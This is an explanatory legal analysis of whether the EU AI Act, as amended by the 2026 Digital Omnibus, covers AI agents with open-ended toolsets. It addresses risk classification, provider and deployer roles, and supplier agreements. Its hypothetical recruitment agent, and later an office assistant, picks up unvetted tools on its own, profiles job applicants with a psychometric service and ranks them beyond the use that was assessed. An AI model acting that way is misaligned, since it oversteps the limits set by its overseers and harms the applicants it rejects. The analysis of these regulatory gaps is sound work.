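# Whether existing AI regulation can handle autonomous agents with open-ended toolsets

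## What is an agent with an open-ended toolset, and what does the EU AI Act require?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, with little human involvement between the steps. A tool is any software outside the model that the agent can call, such as a search service, a database, an email account or a program that runs code. Some agents work from a short list of tools that their maker picked. Others have an open-ended toolset, meaning nobody fixed the set in advance and the agent can find, combine or write tools while it runs.

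The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the most prominent law that such agents have to fit into. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that lawmakers settled the text before agents came into wide use. The Act treats an AI system much as older EU laws treat a lift or a toy. Somebody states the product's purpose and checks it before it goes on sale, and the authorities know whom to contact if it proves dangerous. An agent that gains a new tool months after the check is hard, though perhaps not impossible, to fit into that scheme.

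### The agent loop

Nearly all current agents have a large language model at their centre. On its own such a model only produces text, and ordinary software around it turns some of the text into action. The cycle runs like this:

1. Goal. A person gives the agent a task, say "arrange interviews with the five best applicants". The software passes the task to the model, along with a description of each available tool and the information that the tool needs.
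2. Plan. The model breaks the task into smaller ones and puts them in order: read the applications, pick five, check the interviewers' diaries, write to the applicants.
3. Tool call. The model produces a short structured request that names a tool and fills in the details (calendar, Tuesday, 9 to 12). The surrounding software recognises the request and runs the tool.
4. Result. The tool returns an answer, and the software adds it to the model's input.
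5. Next step. The model produces another tool call or a final answer, depending on the result. If Tuesday is full, it tries Wednesday, or drops the plan and makes a new one.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that sell agents, lists five features that match this cycle: planning, calls to outside tools, steps that no human approves one by one, actions that change something outside the system, and adjustment in response to results. According to the guide, the tool calls are what separate an agent from a plain language model. Agents range from those that ask for human approval before every action to those that never ask.

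Nobody writes out an agent's steps in advance, which makes it harder to test. An agent that takes ten steps and calls one of three tools at each step can follow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences, without counting differences in what it puts into each request, so even a very careful maker has tested only a sample.

Gardhouse and colleagues open their article with a case where a sample of an agent's behaviour was misleading. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, choosing stock and setting prices to make a profit. The first run lost money, partly because the agent kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost. Months later an improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices. But when the same system ran at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. These 2025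 models were much weaker than today's, and the sums were trivial. Still, the problems built up over many steps rather than coming from any single output, and good results in one office did little to predict results in the next.

### Fixed, discovered and self-made tools

The vending agent's makers at least knew roughly which tools it could call. How much a maker can know in advance depends on how open the toolset is, and there are about three degrees of openness.

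With a fixed catalogue of tools, the maker decides which tools the agent has and the software refuses all others. The maker can test each tool, read its documentation and sign a contract with whoever runs it. The agent can still use the tools in many different orders, but the set of tools stays the same.

With discovery at runtime, the agent finds tools while it works by querying a directory or a server that lists what it offers. The Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024, works this way. A server sends the agent's software the names and descriptions of its tools, and it can change the list during a session. The agent's maker may never have heard of a tool that the agent uses, and the agent picks the tool based on a description that the tool's operator wrote.

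An agent can also make its own tools. If it has somewhere to run code, it can write a program for a job that no listed tool does, run it, and keep it for next time. It can also start sub-agents, which are further instances of a model with their own instructions and tools, and give them part of the task. No one can test a tool the agent writes before the agent is sold, because the tool doesn't exist yet. Nannini and colleagues note that the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity explicitly identifies open-ended code execution as a risk.

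These degrees overlap. Even a catalogue of three tools, which looks closed, gives little indication of what the agent can do if one of them is a web browser or a code interpreter. The number of tools matters less than whether any of them gives the agent access to other tools or capabilities.

### How the Act is built

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the AI Act to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, as "product legislation" built around concepts such as "placing on the market" and "putting into service". The definitions in the amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), support this description. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and a deployer is whoever uses it under its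 own authority. The intended purpose is the use that the provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve that purpose, so it measures a system against the use its provider stated.

How much the Act then asks depends on risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page sets out four levels:

- The Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces.
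- High-risk systems carry the main duties. The Commission's examples include credit scoring and CV-sorting software for recruitment.
- Systems with limited risk, such as chatbots, mostly have to make clear that they are AI.
- Everything else carries minimal or no risk.

Most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain older EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A system is also high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the eight areas of use in Annex III, which include employment.

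Articles 9 to 15 require the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk-management process, manage data quality, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give the deployer proper instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must show that the system meets these requirements in a conformity assessment before putting the CE mark on it and selling it. Afterwards, the provider must keep collecting information about the system's use, and some later changes count as a "substantial modification" of the system it assessed. Deployers also have duties, but much of what they can do depends on what the provider has told them.

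General-purpose AI models have a separate set of rules, which lawmakers added late in the negotiations. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and they include the language models inside agents. Their providers have certain duties regardless of what anyone builds on the models. When an agent runs on another company's model, there are therefore two objects to regulate, as Nannini and colleagues put it, and often two different companies to hold responsible.

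Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this design rests on three tacit assumptions: that one can draw a boundary around a system when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that the people responsible have clearly separate roles. They think these assumptions are workable for conventional AI but brittle for agents. The Act's drafters plainly expected some change after deployment, since the Act mentions adaptiveness in its definition of an AI system and includes rules on post-market monitoring. But they more likely had in mind a system that gets better or worse at its job than one that acquires new means of doing it.

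### Whether an agent is an AI system

The EU AI Act covers agents. Article 3(1) defines an AI system by several elements, and Nannini and colleagues find that an agent satisfies all of them.

The system must be machine-based and operate with some level of autonomy. The definition's phrase "varying levels" covers both an agent that asks before each action and one that never asks. The system may adapt after deployment, as an agent does when it stores memories or changes course after a bad result, but the word "may" means that an agent that never adapts would also qualify. The system must have explicit or implicit objectives and infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions or content, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. A sent email or an altered database clearly meets this last element. Gardhouse and colleagues say only that "most" agents qualify, but they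 don't describe one that fails.

The definitions in Article 3 of the EU AI Act hardly mention tools. Input data includes data "directly acquired" by a system, which seems to cover whatever a tool returns. Under the same article, foreseeable misuse can arise from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definitions apply equally to an agent with three tools and an agent with three thousand.

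The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on its public help desk for the Act, says that the existing definitions of system and model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". It also says that people use the term "AI agent" inconsistently and that the law does not define it. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system because it has some form of interface, so the rules for both apply.

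According to the same entry, the Commission's regulatory considerations are "only preliminary at this stage", and it will keep watching and consider new strategies "if need be". Nannini and colleagues quoted the "only preliminary" wording in April 2026 and found that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, had issued no guidance specifically on agents. The entry now gives the Act's revised dates and still contains that wording.

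Nannini and colleagues think the Act deliberately leaves "agent" undefined. It regulates systems by what they do, so that lawmakers don't have to rewrite it whenever engineers find a new way to build them. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to define the term in law. But the Commission's answer settles only whether the Act applies, not how a provider should assess a system whose tools it can't list.

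The term "Agentic AI" entered the Act in July 2026, when the EU adopted an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The law adds an annex of codes that outside assessment bodies use to state which kinds of AI they are competent to examine. The last code is for emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI", but the annex does not define the term. The code changes little for recruitment, since biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems with codes on the list.

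### What applies when

The Omnibus matters to agents mainly because it postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Council of member governments followed on 29 June, less than five weeks before the duties had been due to start. In the Council's press release, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) carries as *Artificial Intelligence*, the lawmakers say they treated this part of the package "with utmost priority".

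The European Union's reasons, given in recital 40 of the new law, are that the technical standards and guidance were late and that the national authorities were too. Both claims are correct. Of the seven main draft standards that Nannini and colleagues examined, only the one on quality management had been through public enquiry by early 2026. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum counted five countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) that had notified the Commission of their contact point for the Act, plus three whose choice was not yet final.

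The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amended articles.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the first eight prohibitions, AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement against model providers, and of the prohibitions and transparency rules |
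| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |

At the start of December 2026, the seller of a recruitment agent must comply with the prohibitions, the softened duty to support staff's AI literacy, and the transparency rules. If the agent chats with applicants, it must tell them they are dealing with AI. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) notes that the AI Office can now also enforce the rules for the models inside agents. The requirements for logging, oversight and conformity assessment that would address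 an agent's tools do not apply for another year.

The high-risk rules will apply to some agents even later. Article 111(2), which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the consolidated Act, exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Recital 39 of the Omnibus adds that a provider who lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Other vendors could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, for example by putting a recruitment agent on the market in November 2027. Neither the article nor the recital specifies whether an agent's design has changed when the agent finds a new tool without an engineer's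 involvement.

### A recruitment agent and its fourth tool

Suppose a software vendor builds a recruitment agent on another firm's language model and first sells it to an employer in January 2028, too late for the exemption for older systems. The vendor treats the agent as high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. When the vendor assesses it, the agent has three tools, which read applications, use a calendar and draft emails. Nannini and colleagues describe much the same agent in their table of common types.

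The framework the agent is built on can also look up tools in an online directory and run code. The vendor leaves both functions on and never tests what the agent might reach through them.

The employer has 200 applications for one job and asks the agent for five people to interview. The agent reads all 200 and finds 40 that meet the requirements about equally well. It can't separate them with its three tools, so it queries the directory and finds a psychometric-scoring service advertised as able to infer traits such as conscientiousness from a person's writing. The agent sends the service the 40 cover letters and gets back a score for each. It then writes and runs a short script that ranks the applicants by combining each score with years of experience. The agent books interviews with the top five and drafts rejections for the rest. Someone in the employer's personnel department approves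 the emails in one batch.

Four parties had a hand in this:

- The model company made the language model, and knows nothing about this employer or this job.
- The vendor built the agent and assessed it with three tools.
- The employer set the task and sent the emails.
- The scoring service answered a request from a piece of software. It has no contract with the vendor, and may not know that the texts came from job applicants.

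The Act's scope also includes affected persons in the EU. Here, that means the applicant, who doesn't know the score exists and is one of the 35 people rejected despite meeting the requirements.

At first sight, the model company is the provider of a general-purpose model, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is that system's deployer. The AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the agent, because different companies made them. The fourth party, the scoring service, is harder to place in the Act, although its scores helped decide who got an interview. Nobody at any of the four decided to give the applicants a psychometric test.

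## When is such an agent a high-risk system?

The vendor in the example classed its recruitment agent as high-risk without much thought, and that triggered the Act's main duties, from logging to the assessment before sale. None of these duties apply to an agent outside that class. Nannini and colleagues compare an agent that screens CVs with one that summarises meeting notes. Both may run on the same model and tool-calling software, but every high-risk duty applies to the CV agent, while only the transparency rules apply to the note-taker.

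The Act's bans apply to every agent, whatever its risk class. The European Commission's help-desk entry on agents highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and says developers may need to build in safeguards against both. But a ban on manipulation won't help a rejected applicant find out which tool produced a score. The duties that might help depend on whether the agent counts as high-risk under Article 6.

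### The two routes in Article 6

The product route, Article 6(1), applies only where the safety law listed in Annex I requires an outside body to assess the product. A clinical agent that suggests diagnoses can qualify as high-risk this way, as a medical device. The Annex III route, Article 6(2), covers only a short list of specific uses in each of eight areas. An agent that answers new employees' questions about company policy is normally not high-risk, even though it works in the employment area.

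The fullest guide to both routes is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months late according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, and took comments until 23 July (DLA Piper, 2026). The guidelines were still a draft on 3 September, the date of *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), a European Partnership for Democracy paper on what they mean for elections. A final version was expected by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, though SRD Rechtsanwälte found no formal timetable. The final version will not be legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow it.

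Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission interprets "evaluate" broadly, so that it includes systems that appreciably influence the hiring decision without making it. One example in its draft is a matching tool that gives recruiters a shortlist of the "top 5 candidates", which they are free to override.

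The vendor's agent does much the same thing, so the vendor classified it correctly. The employee's batch approval of the emails doesn't affect the classification. In the Commission's view, human involvement can't change a system's purpose, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk class by adding a person who signs off.

### Small tasks and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class even though Annex III lists its use. The system must meet one of four conditions:

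- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

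All four conditions for the exemption are meant to cover systems that have no material influence on the outcome. The European Commission wants providers to interpret them narrowly, because the exemption takes away protections for people's fundamental rights.

The Commission's recruitment examples are awkward for agent builders because they closely resemble single tools. The Commission would exempt a system that organises CV information into a searchable database, one that schedules interviews, and one that sends each applicant a personal acknowledgement. The vendor's agent had nearly the same three tools when the vendor assessed it. Could the vendor have claimed an exemption for each tool and avoided the high-risk class?

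The Commission's draft treats several AI components as one system when together they materially influence a decision about a person, and it extends this principle to agentic systems. The vendor's agent picks five people out of 200, so including a calendar function that would be harmless on its own wouldn't keep the agent from being high-risk.

The draft is inconsistent on this point, though. One paragraph counts an agentic system's linked actions together only if they serve "an intended high-risk purpose". A later paragraph, which cites the earlier one by the wrong number, omits that condition and denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, the later paragraph would deny the exemption to an agent that only books interview slots, because it belongs to an agentic system. The omission is probably a mistake,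 since the Commission elsewhere keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are genuinely separable, but a vendor of interview schedulers would want the final version to clarify this.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so such a system is always high-risk if Annex III lists its use. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their reliability, behaviour or performance at work. Inferring conscientiousness from a cover letter clearly meets this definition, though grouping people by age or height doesn't necessarily.

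The rule doesn't change anything for the recruitment agent, which is already high-risk. But suppose another vendor sells an agent only for scheduling interviews, claims the exemption, and leaves the online tool directory switched on. An employer asks the agent to book the five best applicants, and it finds the same psychometric service and starts profiling people.

Whether that makes it high-risk depends on which of two wordings applies. Article 6(3) removes the exemption where a system "performs" profiling, which concerns what the system does. The Commission's explanation of the rule tells providers to ask whether the system is "intended to be used to evaluate personal aspects", which concerns the provider's intent. The two tests nearly always give the same answer for ordinary software, but they can differ on some tasks when an agent picks up tools as it works. The Act's own wording is the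 safer guide, and it points towards classifying the agent as high-risk.

Before selling the system, a provider that claims the exemption must document which condition applies and why the system doesn't profile anyone, and must register the system in a public EU database. The national market surveillance authorities that enforce the rules can overrule the claim, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties. A provider that maintains its agent was never meant for any use listed in Annex III claims no exemption, so it doesn't have to file anything. As a result, an agent sold for all kinds of office work may not be registered anywhere, even though the interview scheduler is.

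### The purpose the provider states

Both Annex III and the exemptions depend on the intended purpose that the provider states, including "the specific context and conditions of use" (Article 3(12)). The provider has to decide the intended purpose before the sale, so a system can be high-risk even if nobody has ever used it. The European Commission concludes that a system whose intended purpose includes no listed use "cannot be classified as high-risk" under Article 6(2).

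The Act has a separate term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for uses that the provider didn't intend but could have predicted. Providers have to address such misuse in their risk management, but only for systems that are already high-risk, so this duty can't bring a new system into the class.

This works well enough for a CV-ranking program, whose use is obvious. But the provider of an agent with an open-ended toolset may not know what customers will do with it, and a truthful statement of purpose might be no more precise than "office tasks". DLA Piper reports that organisations regularly ask whether products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Harvey are automatically high-risk, given that a user could put them to a listed use.

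The European Commission addresses this question in the general part of its draft. It looks at everything the provider publishes about the system, from the terms of service to the advertisements. If this material presents the system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities.

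There is a fair argument for this, since a company that advertises an agent for every office task has stated a purpose, and shortlisting applicants is an office task. The argument against it is that Article 3(12) refers to a use "as specified" by the provider, and it is a stretch to call a use specified when nobody mentioned it. The foreseeability test also seems to be borrowed from the definition of misuse, and the Commission itself says misuse falls outside the intended purpose. No court can settle the point soon, because the high-risk rules for Annex III don't apply until December 2027.

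### An office assistant in the personnel department

The hard cases involve products that nobody bought for recruitment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through one for the think tank CERRE. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series. Microsoft sells exactly this kind of assistant, but the paper's views are Schnurr's own.)

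Schnurr begins with an easy case, in which a company builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose chat system. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and the system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The underlying technology is unchanged, but the company has given it a recruitment purpose, which makes the result a high-risk system.

In the harder version, the company licenses the same chat system as a general assistant for all its employees. The personnel department still screens and ranks candidates by hand, but its staff start using the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Under the Commission's draft, software that displays an applicant's work history unaltered may fall outside point 4(a), and sorting degrees into standard categories can count as preparatory. Labelling material as more or less useful is more than a narrow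 procedural task. A summary lies between these. It has to leave things out, and if it leaves out a certificate the job requires, the recruiter may never know. Still, a summary that only condenses would probably count as preparatory.

Some of the staff then ask for systematic comparisons of candidates by skills, experience and degrees. The European Commission accepts output that gives a person general information, but not a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case. A table of degrees and years of experience might count as general information. If someone types "which of them fits the job best?", the answer is an evaluation, although the product has not changed and its provider does not know that anyone asked.

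Schnurr leaves open whether such uses give the assistant a high-risk purpose, and worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems. The worry is reasonable, since few personnel departments could carry out a conformity assessment. But under a high threshold, an applicant who loses out because of an office assistant's comparison would have much less protection than one rejected by a dedicated ranking tool, despite being no better off.

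Finally, the assistant's provider adds tools, planning and more autonomy, and the company connects the assistant to its internal systems. Suppose a manager now asks it to fill the vacancy in accounts by March. It collects the applications, ranks them and invites three people to interview. The provider licensed it to the employer as an office assistant, and neither of them decided to use AI to select staff.

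Under Article 25(1)(c) of the Act, a third party becomes the provider of a system if they change its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr finds this rule "not well-suited" to a system whose effective purpose emerges from its own behaviour, because the rule depends on a deliberate choice. Schnurr asks the AI Office for guidance on this problem and on cases where staff habits gradually turn a general assistant into a recruitment tool. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

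### Stated purpose, foreseeable use or actual behaviour

How the office assistant comes out depends on what one thinks Article 6 measures.

If only the stated purpose counts, the assistant stays outside the high-risk class at every stage, as long as its provider never mentioned recruitment. This is the most natural reading of "intended to be used", and it lets a provider know its legal position on the day of sale. But it rewards vagueness, because a provider that writes less about what its agent is for is less likely to have it classed as high-risk.

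The Commission's draft removes that reward by counting foreseeable high-risk uses unless the provider has excluded them. On this view, an assistant advertised for "every team" was high-risk from its first sale, whether the personnel staff ask it for summaries or rankings, and even if the customer only ever uses it to book travel. A general agent sold without limits could count as a recruitment tool, a credit scorer and an exam marker at once, and its provider would have to show that it meets the requirements for each. Few providers will attempt that, and most will presumably write exclusions instead.

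A third possibility is to look at what the agent does. Nannini and colleagues come closest to this. In their account, an agent's regulatory position depends on its domain, the kind of external actions it takes, and whose rights those actions affect. They sort agents into nine categories: customer service, recruitment, coding, finance, sales, research, IT operations, healthcare and personal assistance.

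In their table, only recruitment and healthcare agents are high-risk unconditionally, and healthcare arguably shouldn't be, since the category includes agents that just manage appointments. Four other categories become high-risk under certain conditions. For example, a finance agent that checks invoices and triggers payments is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness. A research agent carries lower risk unless its reports feed into a high-risk decision. The table lists no conditions that would make coding, sales or personal assistance agents high-risk. The office assistant would start in one of these three categories and end up in recruitment.

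Classifying an agent by its actions matches the harm best, because the assistant would become high-risk when it starts to rank applicants. But this is a weak interpretation of Article 6, under which classification depends on what the provider intends before the sale. Nannini and colleagues themselves tell providers to ask what deployers will use the agent for and which uses are foreseeable. They offer the list of external actions as a compliance method and call an exhaustive inventory of them the provider's basic task, but nobody can finish that inventory for an agent with an open-ended toolset.

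They also sketch a way to check actions while the agent runs. The provider sorts the agent's possible actions into a four-level tree: domain, business process, type of decision, and individual action. When the agent proposes an action, the surrounding software locates it in the tree and applies the risk label and human oversight assigned to that position. A request to send 40 cover letters to a scoring service would fall under "evaluating candidates" in the recruitment branch, and the software could stop and ask a person. This would at least detect when an office assistant becomes a recruitment tool. But it works only if the software classifies the request correctly, and for a newly discovered tool it must rely mainly on the tool operator's own description.

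### Whether a disclaimer is enough

If silence about high-risk uses makes a general agent high-risk, providers have an obvious reason to exclude those uses in their terms of use. According to the European Commission, an exclusion doesn't help if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. For example, an assistant is high-risk if its terms rule out recruitment but the provider's sales video shows it shortlisting job applicants.

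A more careful provider could repeat the exclusion in the instructions, advertisements and technical documentation, and offer no recruitment templates. This seems to be enough under the draft, which calls for limits that are clear, concrete and coherent across all the material. The draft's test concerns what the provider writes and shows, and doesn't require the software to refuse the task. Nannini and colleagues advise more caution. They say a company that builds a general-purpose agent platform should restrict the platform's purpose both by contract and by technical means, or else design for the strictest class of use it can foresee.

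Their advice makes particular sense for agents. With an ordinary program, a consistent exclusion is effective because an employer that ignores it has knowingly changed the purpose and can be held responsible. But a contract binds only the customer and does not control which tools the software calls. Suppose the provider had excluded recruitment everywhere and the employer had agreed, but the assistant had still ranked the applicants for the accounts job. Recruitment would not have been part of the provider's stated purpose, and the employer would not have chosen it. Under the Commission's approach, it is hard to find a high-risk system in this case, even though the ranking led to interviews for three people.

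Technical limits would close much of this gap. The provider could switch off the tool directory by default, or block the assistant from the folder where applications arrive. An authority that doubts whether an exclusion is sincere should check these settings first, and the provider's brochure second. The Commission's power to add new uses to Annex III does not help, because recruitment is already on the list.

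The scoring service in the recruitment example faces the same test. If its operator advertises it to employers, it is very likely a high-risk system in its own right, since one of the draft's examples is a system that scores applicants' written answers on linguistic criteria. If the operator advertises it for any kind of text, the service too would need a consistent exclusion to avoid being classed as high-risk. Even if its website ruled out recruitment on every page, nobody at the vendor or the employer would have seen the site, because the agent found the service through a directory and received only a short description of the tool.

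## Who is the provider and who is the deployer?

The provider of a high-risk agent does most of the work of making it comply with the Act. The deployer has fewer duties, and other companies that contributed to the result may have none. In the recruitment example, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer on the day of the sale. Article 25 and two definitions in Article 3 determine whether those roles change after the agent sends 40 cover letters to an unfamiliar company. Article 25 can move the provider's duties from one company to another.

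### The two definitions

A company is the provider of an AI system if it develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and then sells it, gives it away or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, the provider can be any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". An AI agent is none of these, so it can't be a provider, however much it does on its own.

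"Putting into service" includes building a system for one's own use. An employer whose IT department assembles a recruitment agent from a purchased model and free software is therefore both the agent's provider and its deployer. It owes both sets of duties and can't leave the provider's duties to the model company. RTR, the Austrian regulator, explains that whoever integrates a model into a system is a provider, whether the model is its own or someone else's.

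A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its performance. An employer must also tell applicants that such a system is helping to decide about them. The Act doesn't define "authority", but the word fits the employer in the example reasonably well. The employer decided to run the agent and chose the job and the applications it would work on, even if it didn't decide which tools the agent would use.

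The same organisation can be a provider of one AI system or model and a deployer of another. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, therefore advises organisations to work out their role separately for each one.

The Act uses "operator" as the collective term for those with a defined role. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, reproduces the list: providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The list does not include companies that supply tools. The scoring service may be the provider of its own AI system, but in relation to the vendor's agent it is only a "third party", a term Article 25 uses but does not define.

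People who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity are not deployers. Suppose a couple ask a personal agent to find them a nanny, and it sends the applicants' letters to the same scoring service. The couple probably have no duties under the Act, although the nannies they reject are in the same position as the applicants the employer turned down. A self-employed plumber who uses the agent to hire an apprentice is a deployer, because hiring an apprentice is a professional activity.

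This exception covers only deployers. If the couple bought the agent, its vendor still has a provider's obligations. If they assembled it themselves, they have arguably put an AI system into service for their own use, and the definition of a provider has no exception for personal use. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have wanted households to carry out conformity assessments. One way to avoid that result is to rely on the words "under its own name or trademark" in the definition, since people rarely brand the software they run at home.

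### How another company becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which carries the text as the Digital Omnibus amended it, gives three ways for this to happen:

- A company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. An employer that renames the vendor's agent after itself on its careers page could fall under this rule, though a contract may leave the duties with the vendor.
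- A company makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which stays high-risk. Roughly, this means a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose.
- A company changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

In Schnurr's example of a substantial modification, a retailer buys a system that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department later reconfigures the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. The retailer has probably become the provider, and must now show that software it didn't write meets the Act's requirements.

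The new provider takes over all the duties in Article 16, including the technical documentation, the quality management system and a conformity assessment. The old provider loses the role only for "that specific AI system". If a vendor has sold 500 copies and one customer modifies its copy, the vendor is still the provider of the other 499.

The old provider must help the new one. The original Act left this duty vague, and the Omnibus made it more specific. The old provider must now give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and grant it targeted technical access, for instance for testing. These duties are subject to trade secret protection.

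The first provider doesn't have to cooperate if it "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception doesn't seem to help the vendor of a recruitment agent, which was high-risk from the start, but it helps the maker of a general office assistant a great deal. Excluding recruitment from the assistant's permitted uses may keep it out of the high-risk class, and also frees its maker from having to cooperate. An employer that ignores the exclusion becomes the provider and has to assess the assistant without its maker's documentation, which in practice it can't do. That may deter some employers, but it won't help applicants much if others go ahead anyway.

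The original provider may not find out that another company has modified its system, because the Act doesn't appear to require that company to inform it, as Schnurr notes. New providers have to register high-risk systems in the EU database, so a diligent original provider could look there. A provider whose customers connect over the internet can rarely see what each of them does with the product, and Schnurr finds it unclear whether the provider has to monitor this.

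### When nobody made the change

Under Article 25(1), a new company becomes the provider only if it adds its name, makes a substantial modification or changes the system's purpose. Schnurr objects that the change-of-purpose rule presumes a deliberate choice, a problem discussed earlier with the office assistant that filled a vacancy by itself. That rule doesn't apply to the recruitment agent, which is already high-risk, but the rule on substantial modification creates much the same difficulty. The Act defines a substantial modification as a kind of "change to an AI system", which can happen without anyone deciding on it, yet a new company becomes the provider only if it makes the change itself.

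If the agent's use of the scoring service is a substantial modification, either the employer or the vendor could be said to have made it. The employer set the goal and ran the agent, but it only asked for five people to interview, which is what the product is for. The vendor left the tool directory switched on, but it did that before the sale and has done nothing since.

Schnurr wants official guidance to divide responsibility between the provider of an agent and the operator in whose environment it acts, but doesn't propose a division. The most defensible default is to keep treating the vendor as the provider. Under Article 25, the vendor loses that role only when someone else has done one of the three things the article lists, and here nobody has. This is hard on a vendor with hundreds of customers whose agents all pick up different tools, but the vendor is the party that could have turned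 the directory off.

### Agreements with tool suppliers

If the vendor remains responsible for the agent, it needs information about the tools the agent uses. Article 25(4) is supposed to ensure that the vendor gets it. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process "used or integrated" in that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

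The Act doesn't list what suppliers should hand over. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a companion to the paper on evolving systems, suggests information that would help the provider meet several of its duties. For risk management, a supplier could state what its product is for, which risks it has found and how it tested for them. For accuracy, it could report typical performance and the conditions that worsen it. The vendor of the recruitment agent would want to know whether anyone had validated the psychometric scores on cover letters, and whether people writing in a second language score lower.

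Suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence don't need an agreement, unless they supply a general-purpose model. This exception depends on the licence, not on the risk. If the agent had downloaded an open-source scoring program and run it itself, Article 25(4) would not have required an agreement with the program's author, even if each applicant's score had stayed the same. An online service that is free of charge but not open-source doesn't qualify, and Schnurr points out that web services are often free to use but rarely open-source.

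The rule is workable for the three tools that the vendor chose. The vendor knows which company runs the calendar service and can ask it to sign an agreement. It can't do this with the scoring service, because the two companies have no connection until the agent sends its request. Neither knows about the other before then, so they can't negotiate or arrange for the supplier to help the vendor. The supplier may not even know that its scores are going into a high-risk system.

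The agent may have accepted the service's standard terms when it signed up, but that is unlikely to be enough. If those terms bind anyone, they probably bind the employer, whose account the agent used. Standard terms for a text-scoring service also won't cover how the service will help a vendor comply with the AI Act.

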